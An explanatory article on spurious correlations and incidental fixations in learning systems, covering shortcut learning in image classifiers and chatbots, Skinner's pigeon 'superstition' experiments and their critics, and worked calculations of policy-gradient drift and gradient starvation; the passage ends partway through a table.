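# Spurious Correlations and Incidental Fixations in Learning Systems

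## What spurious correlations and fixations are

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a feature and the right answer that does not come from the task itself and may not hold in other data. Systems that learn from examples often pick up such links along with what their developers meant to teach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-recognition service a photo of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but not cow. Chatbots acquire verbal habits in a related way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch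 of GPT-5.1.

In the cow example, the animal's shape is the core feature, the one that determines the right answer. The grass is an incidental feature, which accompanied the right answer in training but doesn't matter to the task. A shortcut is a learned rule, such as "grass means cow", that uses an incidental feature and scores well on data like the training data. A fixation is a habit of output or action, acquired from incidental patterns, that recurs where nothing calls for it. Fixations don't necessarily make an answer wrong. An explanation of compound interest with a goblin in it can still be correct, which is partly why such habits can go unnoticed for months.

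Whether a feature is incidental depends on the task. If a system has to guess where a photograph was taken, the grass would be a core feature and the cow perhaps a distraction. Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. The phase of the moon drives both, so the link is spurious to a statistician, yet a model could predict tides from it fairly well. Few machine-learning researchers use the causal definition. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, 12 (4%) used it, while 126 (44%) used a definition based on whether the correlation carries over to new data and 104 (36%) one based on whether it is relevant to the task; some papers used both. The definition at the head of this section combines those two criteria.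 Its drawback is that someone has to decide what the task is, and people will disagree in hard cases.

### Why the data may not settle the rule

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned the location rule, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

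A learning system is weakly constrained when its data, feedback or objective leaves many different rules equally successful. Researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting point of training. The models scored alike on data like the training data but diverged on tests built to probe particular weaknesses, so something other than the data must have determined which rule each model learned. A learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data equally well is its inductive bias.

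Not every shortcut arises just because the training data fails to rule it out. D'Amour and colleagues also describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink may have carried information missing from the rest of the picture. If so, the rule that scored best on the training data had to use the ink, and the data pushed the learner towards the shortcut instead of merely permitting it.

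### What they are not

Language models choose words partly at random, so a single odd answer may be an accident. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built an automated search for inappropriate habits in chat models and then checked whether what it found was accidental. They took the top 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in mathematics, where the search had found little, the failures recurred at average rates in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered the rates only slightly, which would not happen if the failures were random errors.

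Memorising single examples, usually called overfitting, is also different from learning a shortcut. A model that has only memorised the answers to its training pictures fails on new pictures from the same source. A shortcut still works on those new pictures but fails when the source changes. The standard test in machine learning cannot detect this failure because it uses a random portion of the same data, set aside for testing.

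A fixation also differs from an ordinary wrong belief. When Murray and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. If the model had simply learned a false sum, it would have given a different number. Murray and colleagues conclude that some feature of the prompt triggered a habit of contradicting the user, although they could not directly observe which feature. Teaching the model more arithmetic would presumably not help.

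### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer, and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The goal is normally to reduce the average loss over the whole training set.

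This training procedure does not distinguish core features from incidental ones. If using grass as a cue reduces the loss, the weights shift so that grass counts for more. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds that a model that minimises average loss will favour the incidental feature when that feature tracks the label closely and is easier to learn than the core one.

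Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train them further, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, and the loss measures how low a probability the model assigned to each word of the example. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs instead of copying examples, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

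The score can come from a mechanical check that gives, say, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. For qualities that no simple check can capture, such as helpfulness or tone, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because the reward model is also trained, it can have shortcuts too. In this kind of RL, a single score usually covers the whole answer, so an incidental phrase in a high-scoring answer can become more likely along with the parts that earned the score.

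### Cows, camels and two kinds of error

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, distributed as follows.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand gets 475 + 475 = 950 pictures right, or 95%. It gets all 25 cows on sand and all 25 camels on grass wrong, so it scores 0% on both sets. These 50 pictures make up the minority groups, the training examples in which the incidental feature does not appear with its usual right answer.

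Average error is the share of all pictures that the rule gets wrong, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Worst-group error is the highest error rate among the four combinations of animal and background, here 100%. A rule that used the animal's shape and was always right would score zero on both. Average error also depends on the mix of pictures. In a test set with 250 pictures of each combination, the background rule would have an average error of 50%, while its worst-group error would stay at 100%.

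Once a network has learned the background rule, training on 950 of the 1,000 pictures in the table changes it little. The other 50 contradict the rule, but a large network can memorise these exceptions and keep the rule.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land, mostly in the natural pairings. Of its 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network, trained until it stopped improving, classified the training pictures perfectly in every group (each combination of bird and background), so checking the training results group by group would not have revealed a problem. On new pictures it was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% of the time in its worst group. These results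 are consistent with the network relying on the background and memorising the exceptions, though accuracy alone cannot prove that it did. Researchers still use the dataset, in harsher versions. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report what they believe is the first worst-group accuracy above 90% when the training data contain no birds on mismatched backgrounds.

### Measuring reliance on a cue

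Error rates for separate groups show where a model fails but not why. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and found an error of 19.06% at camera sites used in training and 41.04% at new sites. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The gap shrank by about half, which suggests that the background was not its only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises the same problem for CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. Accuracy may fall because the model confuses similar classes, and high accuracy does not prove that the model used the object.

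The remedy is a counterfactual test, which compares a system's behaviour on the same input with and without the incidental feature:

effect of the cue = rate of the behaviour with the cue − rate of the behaviour without it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied this to a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by RL on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and attached a meaningless label, styled like a web-index reference, to the factual questions only. Then they put the label on school mathematics problems, where a web search is no use. The model searched on 40.1% of the problems with the label and on 0.9% of the same problems without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. When they trained the model without the label, the difference was only 1.4 points, which rules out that the label would have prompted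 the searches anyway. The model answered about as many problems correctly with the label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so a developer who looked only at the answers could easily have missed the unnecessary searches.

Adding or removing a cue can disturb a system for reasons unrelated to the cue's meaning, so careful tests subtract that effect. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They erased an object from a photograph, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. They then took the error rate on that question and subtracted the error rate on a question about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited picture, so that a model that tends to say "yes" to everything would not appear to rely on the scene. They made a similar subtraction for misleading words pasted into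 pictures. Among nine models not used to design the score, it closely predicted which ones would be misled by handwritten stickers on real objects (a rank correlation of 0.93).

Psychologists have a measure with the same arithmetic and a different subject. Contingency is the probability of an outcome when a cue or action is present minus its probability when it is absent:

contingency = P(outcome | cue) − P(outcome | no cue)

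*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a pill that 100 patients take and another 100 do not. In each group, 80 patients recover. The contingency, which is the difference between the two recovery rates, is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the records give no reason to think that the pill does anything. People who see records like these often believe the pill works anyway, perhaps because the 80 patients who took it and recovered are hard to ignore.

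Contingency describes the events a learner encounters, whereas the counterfactual measure describes what the learner does. This distinction matters when comparing machines with superstitious people. In the cow and camel table, the probability that a picture shows a cow is 475/500 = 0.95 on grass and 25/500 = 0.05 on sand, so the contingency is 0.90. A classifier that relies on grass has therefore found a relation that exists in its data but does not hold elsewhere, while the patient who credits the pill sees a relation that was never in the records.

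Four explanations of how such errors arise recur in the literature on animals, people and machines. The first is accidental reward, in which learners strengthen whatever they happened to be doing before a reward arrived. The second attributes the errors mainly to the learner's own tendencies, which favour certain patterns before any reward or example has singled them out. The third is that the pattern is present in the training data and the learner reproduces it accurately. The fourth is that a learner sensitive enough not to miss real associations will also form false ones. These explanations differ on what random rewards do, when associations form, whether greater capability prevents them and why they outlast their causes. They also differ on whether repairs reveal that a core feature was missing or merely outweighed, and on how closely a model's fixation resembles an animal's superstition.

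## The view that learners strengthen whatever happened before a reward

The accidental-reward explanation goes back to the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who argued in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) that a reward strengthens an action it closely follows, whether or not the action produced the reward. An animal is always doing something when food arrives, so some mistaken habits seem almost unavoidable. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), who disputed the idea, describe it as a positive feedback loop. An accidental pairing makes the action more frequent, so the action is more likely to be under way when the next reward comes, and that pairing strengthens it again.

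### Skinner's pigeons

Skinner kept his pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds in the main experiment, a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing, a procedure psychologists call response-independent reward. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these habits to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

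On this account, habits should also form more readily when feedings are close together. Just after eating, a pigeon usually stays near the hopper and often faces the wall where the food disappeared. Ten seconds later it could be anywhere in the cage. If the interval is short, the bird will probably be doing much the same thing at the second feeding as at the first. A short interval also leaves less time for unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although he could lengthen the interval to two minutes for one bird with an established habit without any sign that the habit was weakening.

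Skinner recorded one bird mechanically. The clock fed it once a minute, and over many hours a sharp movement of its head to the left grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner switched the clock off, the bird made more than 10,000 further responses before it almost stopped, and that persistence needs its own explanation. The hop came back when regular feeding resumed. Skinner let it die out again and restarted the feeding, but this time the bird took up walking about the cage, and the hop never returned. This may be the paper's best evidence for the accidental-reward view, because the same bird acquired two different habits in the same cage.

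Skinner compared the pigeons to card players who perform rituals to change their luck. He thought a few coincidences between the ritual and a good hand were enough to keep the ritual going through many failures. He also mentioned the bowler who twists an arm and shoulder after releasing the ball. Skinner conceded that this movement is not arbitrary, because it resembles movements that do steer a ball while it is still in the hand, but he was asking why a response persists rather than which response is selected.

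The contingency in this experiment is zero in the long run, since food comes equally often whether or not the bird turns. But if a bird happened to turn before each of its first three feedings, its experience so far links turning with food. As the habit grows, the bird spends less time doing anything else, so it has fewer chances to find that food comes anyway. Skinner noted that because pigeons behave in a fairly regular sequence after eating, a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever they tend to do 15 seconds after a meal. The rewards may therefore not have been fully independent of the birds' behaviour, although they were designed to be.

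Skinner's experiment is famous, but its published evidence is limited. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's paper omits the number of sessions, the method for identifying responses and how close in time each response came to the food. According to a review by Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, the paper's only quantitative data are the mechanical record of the hopping bird. Skinner stood by his observation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he wrote that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration.

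Some later work supported him. In *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) rewarded untrained pigeons for their first three pecks at a key and then gave them food regardless of what they did. They went on pecking through about 50 sessions. If three coincidences can have the same effect as three earned rewards, superstitious behaviour should be common, and Neuringer concluded that it was. Ingvarsson and Fernandez counter with experiments in which pigeons first learned to peck for food and then received it at similar intervals whether or not they pecked. Pecking often fell to nearly zero, although pecks had repeatedly come just before food during training. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also warn that continued pecking does not show that accidental reward maintained it, because pigeons will peck a lit key that regularly precedes food even when pecking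 cancels the food.

### People under similar conditions

Experiments on people found the effect in at most about half of the participants. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious behavior in humans*, gave 20 undergraduates access to three large levers without asking them to do anything specific. Points appeared on a counter, with a red lamp and a short buzzer, at fixed or varying intervals of 30 or 60 seconds. Coloured signals also came on, with no consistent relation to the points. Three students (15%) developed persistent superstitious behaviour. One made a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, and another touched many things in the booth. The third showed a sensory superstition, which is a bias in responding tied to meaningless signals. Ono concluded that accidental reward can shape stable habits in people but does not do so consistently.

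Children may be more susceptible. Wagner and Morris (1980), in *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, used a mechanical clown that delivered marbles, which 12 preschool children could later exchange for toys. Six children received a marble every 15 seconds and six every 30 seconds. Between a third and a half of the children acquired superstitious behaviours such as touching the clown or making faces. Four others had a dominant behaviour that the researchers hesitated to call superstitious, and three showed very little of any particular behaviour. The researchers published what seems to be the same experiment in 1987, and the share usually given for that version is more than half. With only 12 children, a stricter or looser definition of superstitious behaviour could explain the difference.

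A defender of Skinner could attribute Ono's low figure to weaker rewards and longer intervals, which seems fair. A point on a counter is a poor reward compared with food for a hungry bird, and Ono's intervals were at least twice as long as the 15 seconds that worked so well on pigeons. The children's results fit this explanation less well, because doubling the interval made no detectable difference, though with groups of six only a large difference would have been detectable.

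Better evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment that deliberately changed the timing. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward at unpredictable times, about every 30 seconds on average, and pressing the other never earned anything. Many people kept pressing the useless button, often because they had pressed it shortly before a rewarded press on the working one. Catania and Cutts then added a delay so that a press on the working button could not be rewarded right after a press on the useless one. People then pressed the useless button less or stopped pressing it, as expected if closeness to the reward was maintaining the behavior.

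Ingvarsson and Fernandez are not convinced even here, because the change in procedure might have altered behaviour in some other way. Their more general objection is that people can talk to themselves. A participant who notices a coincidence may form a rule ("long pulls work") and act on it. The coincidence then affects behaviour through a belief, and need not have strengthened the action directly. Machines are useful here because a researcher can write down the whole learning rule and check whether accidental reward alone is sufficient.

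### The loop in a learning algorithm

Take a system with two possible actions, A and B, both of which always earn a reward of 1. Its policy, the rule that sets how often it picks each action, has a single adjustable number θ, called the logit. The probability of A is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

so θ = 0 gives p = 0.5, and a larger θ makes A more likely. The plainest form of reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient update, works on whichever action the system has just chosen:

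change in θ = step size × reward × slope of the log-probability of the chosen action

The slope measures how fast the logarithm of that action's probability rises as θ rises. It is 1 − p for A and −p for B. With a step size of 1, the expected change is therefore

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) = 0

On average, then, training favours neither action. But every actual update strengthens the action that the system happened to choose. From p = 0.5, one choice of A moves θ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of A to about 0.62, while one choice of B would have moved it to about 0.38. A run of A's continues like this:

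| Choices of A in a row | Logit θ | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.83 |

A system that chose at random and learned nothing would start with five A's about 3% of the time. Here the figure is about 13%, and it is the same for five B's, because each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, as in the pigeon's feedback loop.

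A strong preference is also hard to reverse. At p = 0.99, a choice of B lowers θ by 0.99, which reduces the probability of A only to about 0.97. The policy can always drift back, since the probability of B never reaches zero. But if training ends with p near 0.99, the system keeps a preference for A that arose entirely by chance. Another run with a different random seed might have ended with a preference for B.

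### Baselines and batches

The drift arises because a reward of 1 strengthens an action even when every alternative would have earned the same. Most modern methods subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward:

change in θ = step size × (reward − average reward) × slope

In this example each reward equals the average, so the bracket is zero and θ does not change. Subtracting the average solves the problem completely here only because the rewards never vary. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, whatever the system does. The average is now 0.5, and from p = 0.5 a rewarded choice of A raises θ by 0.25, while an unrewarded one lowers it by 0.25. Choosing A no longer strengthens A on average, which breaks the feedback loop, but the policy still drifts at random. The coin-toss case is closer to Skinner's experiment, where food came at some moments and not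 at others.

Larger batches weaken the drift in a different way. Go back to the constant reward without a baseline, and let the system make N choices before each update and average the results. If k of the choices were A, then

change in θ = k/N − p

At p = 0.5 the typical size of this change (its standard deviation) is 0.5/√N. That is 0.5 for a single choice and 0.05 for a batch of 100, which would move the probability of A only from 0.50 to about 0.51. The larger batch reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it, and a developer who also raised the step size tenfold would bring it back to its old size.

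Averaging does not remove real differences in reward, so if A truly earned more than B, the expected change would favour A at any batch size. The same reasoning applies, at least roughly, to an incidental phrase in a chatbot's high-scoring answer. Over many answers, the accidental changes for and against the phrase should mostly cancel. If the scorer gives slightly higher scores to answers containing the phrase, the changes will instead favour it on average, and a larger batch will make that trend steadier. Accidental reward therefore explains habits that differ between training runs better than habits that return in every run. A policy with one adjustable number is much simpler than a language model, but researchers have also tested random rewards on language models directly.

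### Superstition in game-playing agents

Two groups applied Skinner's word, "superstition", to agents that learned to play video games. Both used networks far smaller than today's leading models. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) built games in which the obvious rewards lead away from the best strategy. In one game, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can hand them to three "bankers", who take the coins at once and pay back more later. The green banker turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turns 5 into 10 after 90. The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

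The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points. Early in training, the agents bumped into all the bankers by accident and scored fairly well. They then learned to avoid the immediate loss and stopped using the blue banker, then the red, and finally the green. Later they rediscovered the green banker, and all five settled on the same routine. They collected the coins, invested with the green banker, ran to the far right of the board, and waited in a corner until the banker returned. Some always waited in the top corner and others in the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have earned more, because the agent could have reinvested sooner.

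Bontrager and colleagues used "superstition" to describe the agents' habit of returning to a spot that had no effect on the payout. They assumed that an agent had once wandered to the spot after investing and was standing there when the reward came. Training maintained the investing because it was necessary, but there was little pressure to drop the walk that followed it. When they repeated the training, the agent learned to run to a different spot.

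They also proposed that the agent may have used the walk to the far corner to predict when the reward would arrive, because the walk took about as long as the green banker's delay. The walk would then have been useful, though inefficient. All five agents went to the far right, which seems to favour this reading, since pure accident should have left some of them waiting closer to the banker. Changing the length of the delay or the size of the board could have helped to test it. Bontrager and colleagues suggested that a larger board might have let the agents learn to use the slower bankers too, but they did not report trying one.

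Developers at the games company Ubisoft tried to prevent this problem when they trained agents for a skating game between two teams of three (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*). Every member of a team received the same reward when the team passed a checkpoint or scored, and the opposing team could receive a penalty at the same time. An agent at the far end of the arena might therefore get credit for whatever it was doing when a teammate scored. The developers considered the agents susceptible to superstition as a result, so they increased the batch size. The arithmetic above suggests that this should help, but they did not report how much it did.

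Iskander and colleagues also blocked actions that were impossible at the time, a technique called action masking, which they described as imperative for overcoming superstition. Without it, training was unstable, and when they used penalties, the agents eventually stopped acting. They don't explain the mechanism, but presumably an agent could attempt an unavailable move, see its team score a moment later, and become more likely to attempt the useless move again. Masking prevents that kind of accident, while a larger batch only reduces its effect on training.

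### How arbitrary are the habits?

If accident alone selects habits, they should differ between individuals and have no special connection with the reward. Skinner took the variety among his birds as a sign of this, but later studies that recorded behaviour more systematically found much less variety. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that free food is unlikely to produce habits peculiar to one animal, and tends instead to bring out behaviour typical of the species and related to finding food. Timing is also a poor guide to which habit prevails. In a 1971 re-examination that Steele describes, pecking abruptly replaced the behaviour that had most often come just before the food.

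Skinner could repeat that he was explaining persistence, not selection. That protects part of the account, but accidental reward then no longer explains why a learner has one habit instead of another. The two-action example has the same gap. It began at p = 0.5, where the choice between A and B is pure luck, but real learners almost never start out indifferent between all their possible actions. If the example had begun at p = 0.9, the first reward would have strengthened A nine times out of ten, and the likely outcome would have depended far more on the starting policy than on any coincidence.

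## The view that the learner's own tendencies pick the pattern

On the second explanation, a learner's existing tendencies determine which habit or shortcut it develops, and rewards and examples only give those tendencies something to act on. If that is right, different birds in the same cage, or different training runs on the same data, should end up with much the same pattern.

### Six pigeons, second by second

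Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure with six pigeons and observed them much more closely. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behaviour, recording what each bird did in every second after a feeding. Four birds received free food, every 12 seconds on one schedule and at irregular intervals averaging about 8 seconds on another. Two of these four later had to earn their food by pecking a lit key once 12 seconds had passed since the last feeding. The other two of the six birds worked only under that requirement.

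Each bird settled into a rigid sequence with two parts. Interim activities, such as turning in quarter circles, flapping the wings and pecking the floor, filled the early part of the interval, when food was unlikely. These activities differed a good deal from bird to bird. The terminal response started later, about 6 to 8 seconds after a feeding on the 12-second schedule, and usually continued until the food came. In all four birds on free food, it ended up as pecking at the wall that held the food hopper. It also followed the chance of food quite closely. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, and during that gap two birds pecked slightly less and one of them briefly went back to turning.

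Accidental reward makes it hard to explain how the pecking began. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper, so food followed that posture more often than any other behaviour. Steele notes that Bird 49 spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food in this position for seven sessions. In the eighth session it switched to pecking the wall and never switched back. Skinner's feedback loop should have maintained the earlier habit of keeping the head in the hopper. Bird 29 was a partial exception, because it kept its head in the hopper through all 26 sessions on the irregular schedule and began pecking only after it moved to the regular one.

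When the birds had to earn their food, the sequence of interim and terminal behaviour looked much the same, and they pecked no faster than they had for free food. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement mostly determines where a pigeon pecks. They conceded that a count of pecks on one key-sized patch of wall would have been higher for the birds that had to earn their food, which may be why an earlier experiment had found slower pecking when food was free.

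They explained most of the pecking as stimulus substitution. Food makes a pigeon peck, and once the bird has learned when food is due, the time itself brings on the pecking. They did not think this covered every case, and proposed a broader scheme modelled on evolution. In this scheme, a situation first brings out a limited, non-random set of behaviours suited to it, and reward then eliminates most of them.

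The variety of behavior Skinner saw in his birds may not contradict this view. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that he had sometimes recorded interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training. That explanation does not fit the bird that hopped faster as feeding time approached.

### Changing the habit by changing the rewards

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, also found that birds behaved like one another, but the behaviour they shared was different. They fed four pigeons every 15 seconds. Within the first two days, all four tended to circle away from the hopper after eating and then return to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. None of them pecked the wall, so the result was hard to reconcile with stimulus substitution as well as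 with Skinner's account. *Predictable Peckers*, a letter in the APS Observer, claims that all pigeons peck around feeding time, which is too strong given these birds.

Further experiments tried to push the behaviour around with rewards:

| What the researchers changed | What the birds did |
|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn for food, then made the food free | Pecking and turning declined rapidly, and wall behaviour replaced them |
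| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | Wall behaviour disappeared, then came back |
| Gave food early if a bird stayed near the hopper | Time near the hopper did not rise consistently |
| Withheld food if a bird was near the hopper | All four developed wall behaviour anyway; it later declined in three |

Skinner's best evidence was a hopping bird that took up walking when the food restarted, but the four birds in the second experiment went back to what they had done before. The last experiment is the strongest evidence, because accidental reward can hardly establish a behaviour that cancels the reward. The behaviour later declined in three birds, which shows that consequences had some influence. However, instead of taking up arbitrary new habits, those birds stood away from the hopper or circled, as other pigeons had done when given free food.

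Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's normal food-seeking behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts. When they put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled around it much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. The account also fits other species. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, ring-necked doves, which are close relatives of pigeons, behave in similar ways when food arrives regardless of what they do, while chickens almost exclusively scratch and peck at the floor.

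### The reply from the reward side

Skinner was not persuaded. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he called accidental reward some of the best evidence for the power of conditioning and suggested that Staddon and Simmelhag may have challenged it for that reason. His remark is about their motives and does not address their data.

A better reply comes from López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*. They accept that food induces certain behaviours and that these tend to come in an inherited order, but argue that food then strengthens whichever of these behaviours happen close to it, even if the animal's action has no effect on the food. Most of their evidence concerns rats, which drink large amounts of water, usually soon after eating, when they receive food at intervals. In one experiment,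 rats received a pellet every two minutes and had access to water only in the first 30 seconds of each interval or only in the last 30. Both groups developed the drinking habit, though the group with late access drank less, and when the researchers swapped the times, the rats' drinking moved accordingly. An induced behaviour can respond to reward, since in another experiment rats that could bring the next pellet forward by licking the water spout licked about four times as much as rats that received pellets at the same moments without that control.

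López-Tolsa and Pellón also propose that drinking starts close to the next pellet, where food can reinforce it, and that behaviours more closely tied to the food later push it towards the start of the interval. In an unpublished experiment with pellets every 30 seconds, one group of rats at first began drinking 22 seconds after a pellet and eventually after about 10. This fits the proposal, but each group had only five rats. Four developed the drinking habit in the group with longer sessions and two in the other, and the difference in drinking between the groups was not statistically significant.

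The two sides are now closer than the original dispute suggests. López-Tolsa and Pellón do not claim that reward can reinforce every behaviour, and Staddon and Simmelhag never denied that reward selects among behaviours. The two sides still disagree about whether nearness to food helps to establish and maintain a behaviour that the animal was disposed to produce. The animal's disposition seems to be the main influence on which behaviour becomes the habit.

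### Simplicity bias in networks

A network's tendencies come from its architecture, its training algorithm and the form in which it receives features. The best known is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple features rather than complex ones that predict the answer equally well.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a simple feature and a complex one each gave the right answer. In one dataset, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could have used either half or both. The networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. On synthetic data with features of varying complexity, scrambling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to chance,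 while scrambling all the others had no effect. The result held across several architectures and optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes).

These datasets isolate the learner's contribution unusually well, because nothing in the data favoured the digit and coincidence would not have produced the same choice every time. However, the researchers decided in advance what counted as a feature and which one was simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier work had relied on such partly artificial data because it lacked a general definition of a feature, and they supplied one for networks with a single hidden layer. It is also doubtful that networks attend only to the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph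 task and reports that networks do generally attend to the photograph, if the top-ranked components in an analysis of their spectra are taken as their most important features. This doesn't overturn the original result about the networks' answers, but it suggests that a network can pick up a feature without relying on it.

### How one feature starves another

One mechanism behind simplicity bias is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to any feature that a network learns faster than the rest. Once that feature is enough to classify an example correctly, the example produces almost no gradient, so the network learns little from it about the other features. In their illustration, moving the training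 points slightly made two classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual methods against overfitting did not change this.

A classifier with two weights is enough to see the effect. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The incidental feature has size 1 and the core feature has size 0.2, and in the training data both always have the same sign as the label. The classifier computes

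score = w₁ × incidental feature + w₂ × core feature

and answers with the sign of the score. The margin m is y × score, here w₁ + 0.2w₂, and it is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Both weights start at zero, and each step of gradient descent changes them as follows:

change in w₁ = step size × g × 1

change in w₂ = step size × g × 0.2

where g = 1 / (1 + e^m)

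The two lines differ only in the size of the feature, so w₂ is always one-fifth of w₁. The core feature contributes 0.2 × w₂, or 0.04 × w₁, to the score, while the incidental feature contributes w₁. The incidental feature's contribution is 25 times larger because a feature's size affects both how fast its weight grows and the result of multiplying the feature by that weight. If the features conflict on a new example, the incidental one outweighs the core one, and the classifier always gets the example wrong, however long it has trained.

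The starvation comes from the factor g, which both weights share. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. After 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1, the margin is about 4.6 and g is about 0.01, so learning has nearly stopped for both features. The incidental feature produced almost all of that margin. If the core feature had been the only one available, the same training would have raised its contribution to 1.31, about seven times the 0.18 it actually reached.

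No training example in this calculation favours the incidental feature. If a developer rescaled the core feature to size 1, the two features would contribute equally, although the data would contain the same information. An optimiser that changed both weights by equal amounts would reduce the ratio of their contributions from 25:1 to 5:1. Size here represents whatever makes a feature easy for a particular learner to use.

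### What a few conflicting examples change

In the next case, the incidental feature points the wrong way in 5% of the training examples, the same share as in the table of cows and camels, and the core feature is still always right. The contributions after 1,000 steps are as follows.

| Training data | Incidental feature | Core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Features always agree | 4.43 | 0.18 |
| Features conflict in 5% of examples | 2.60 | 0.46 |
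| Core feature only | none | 1.31 |

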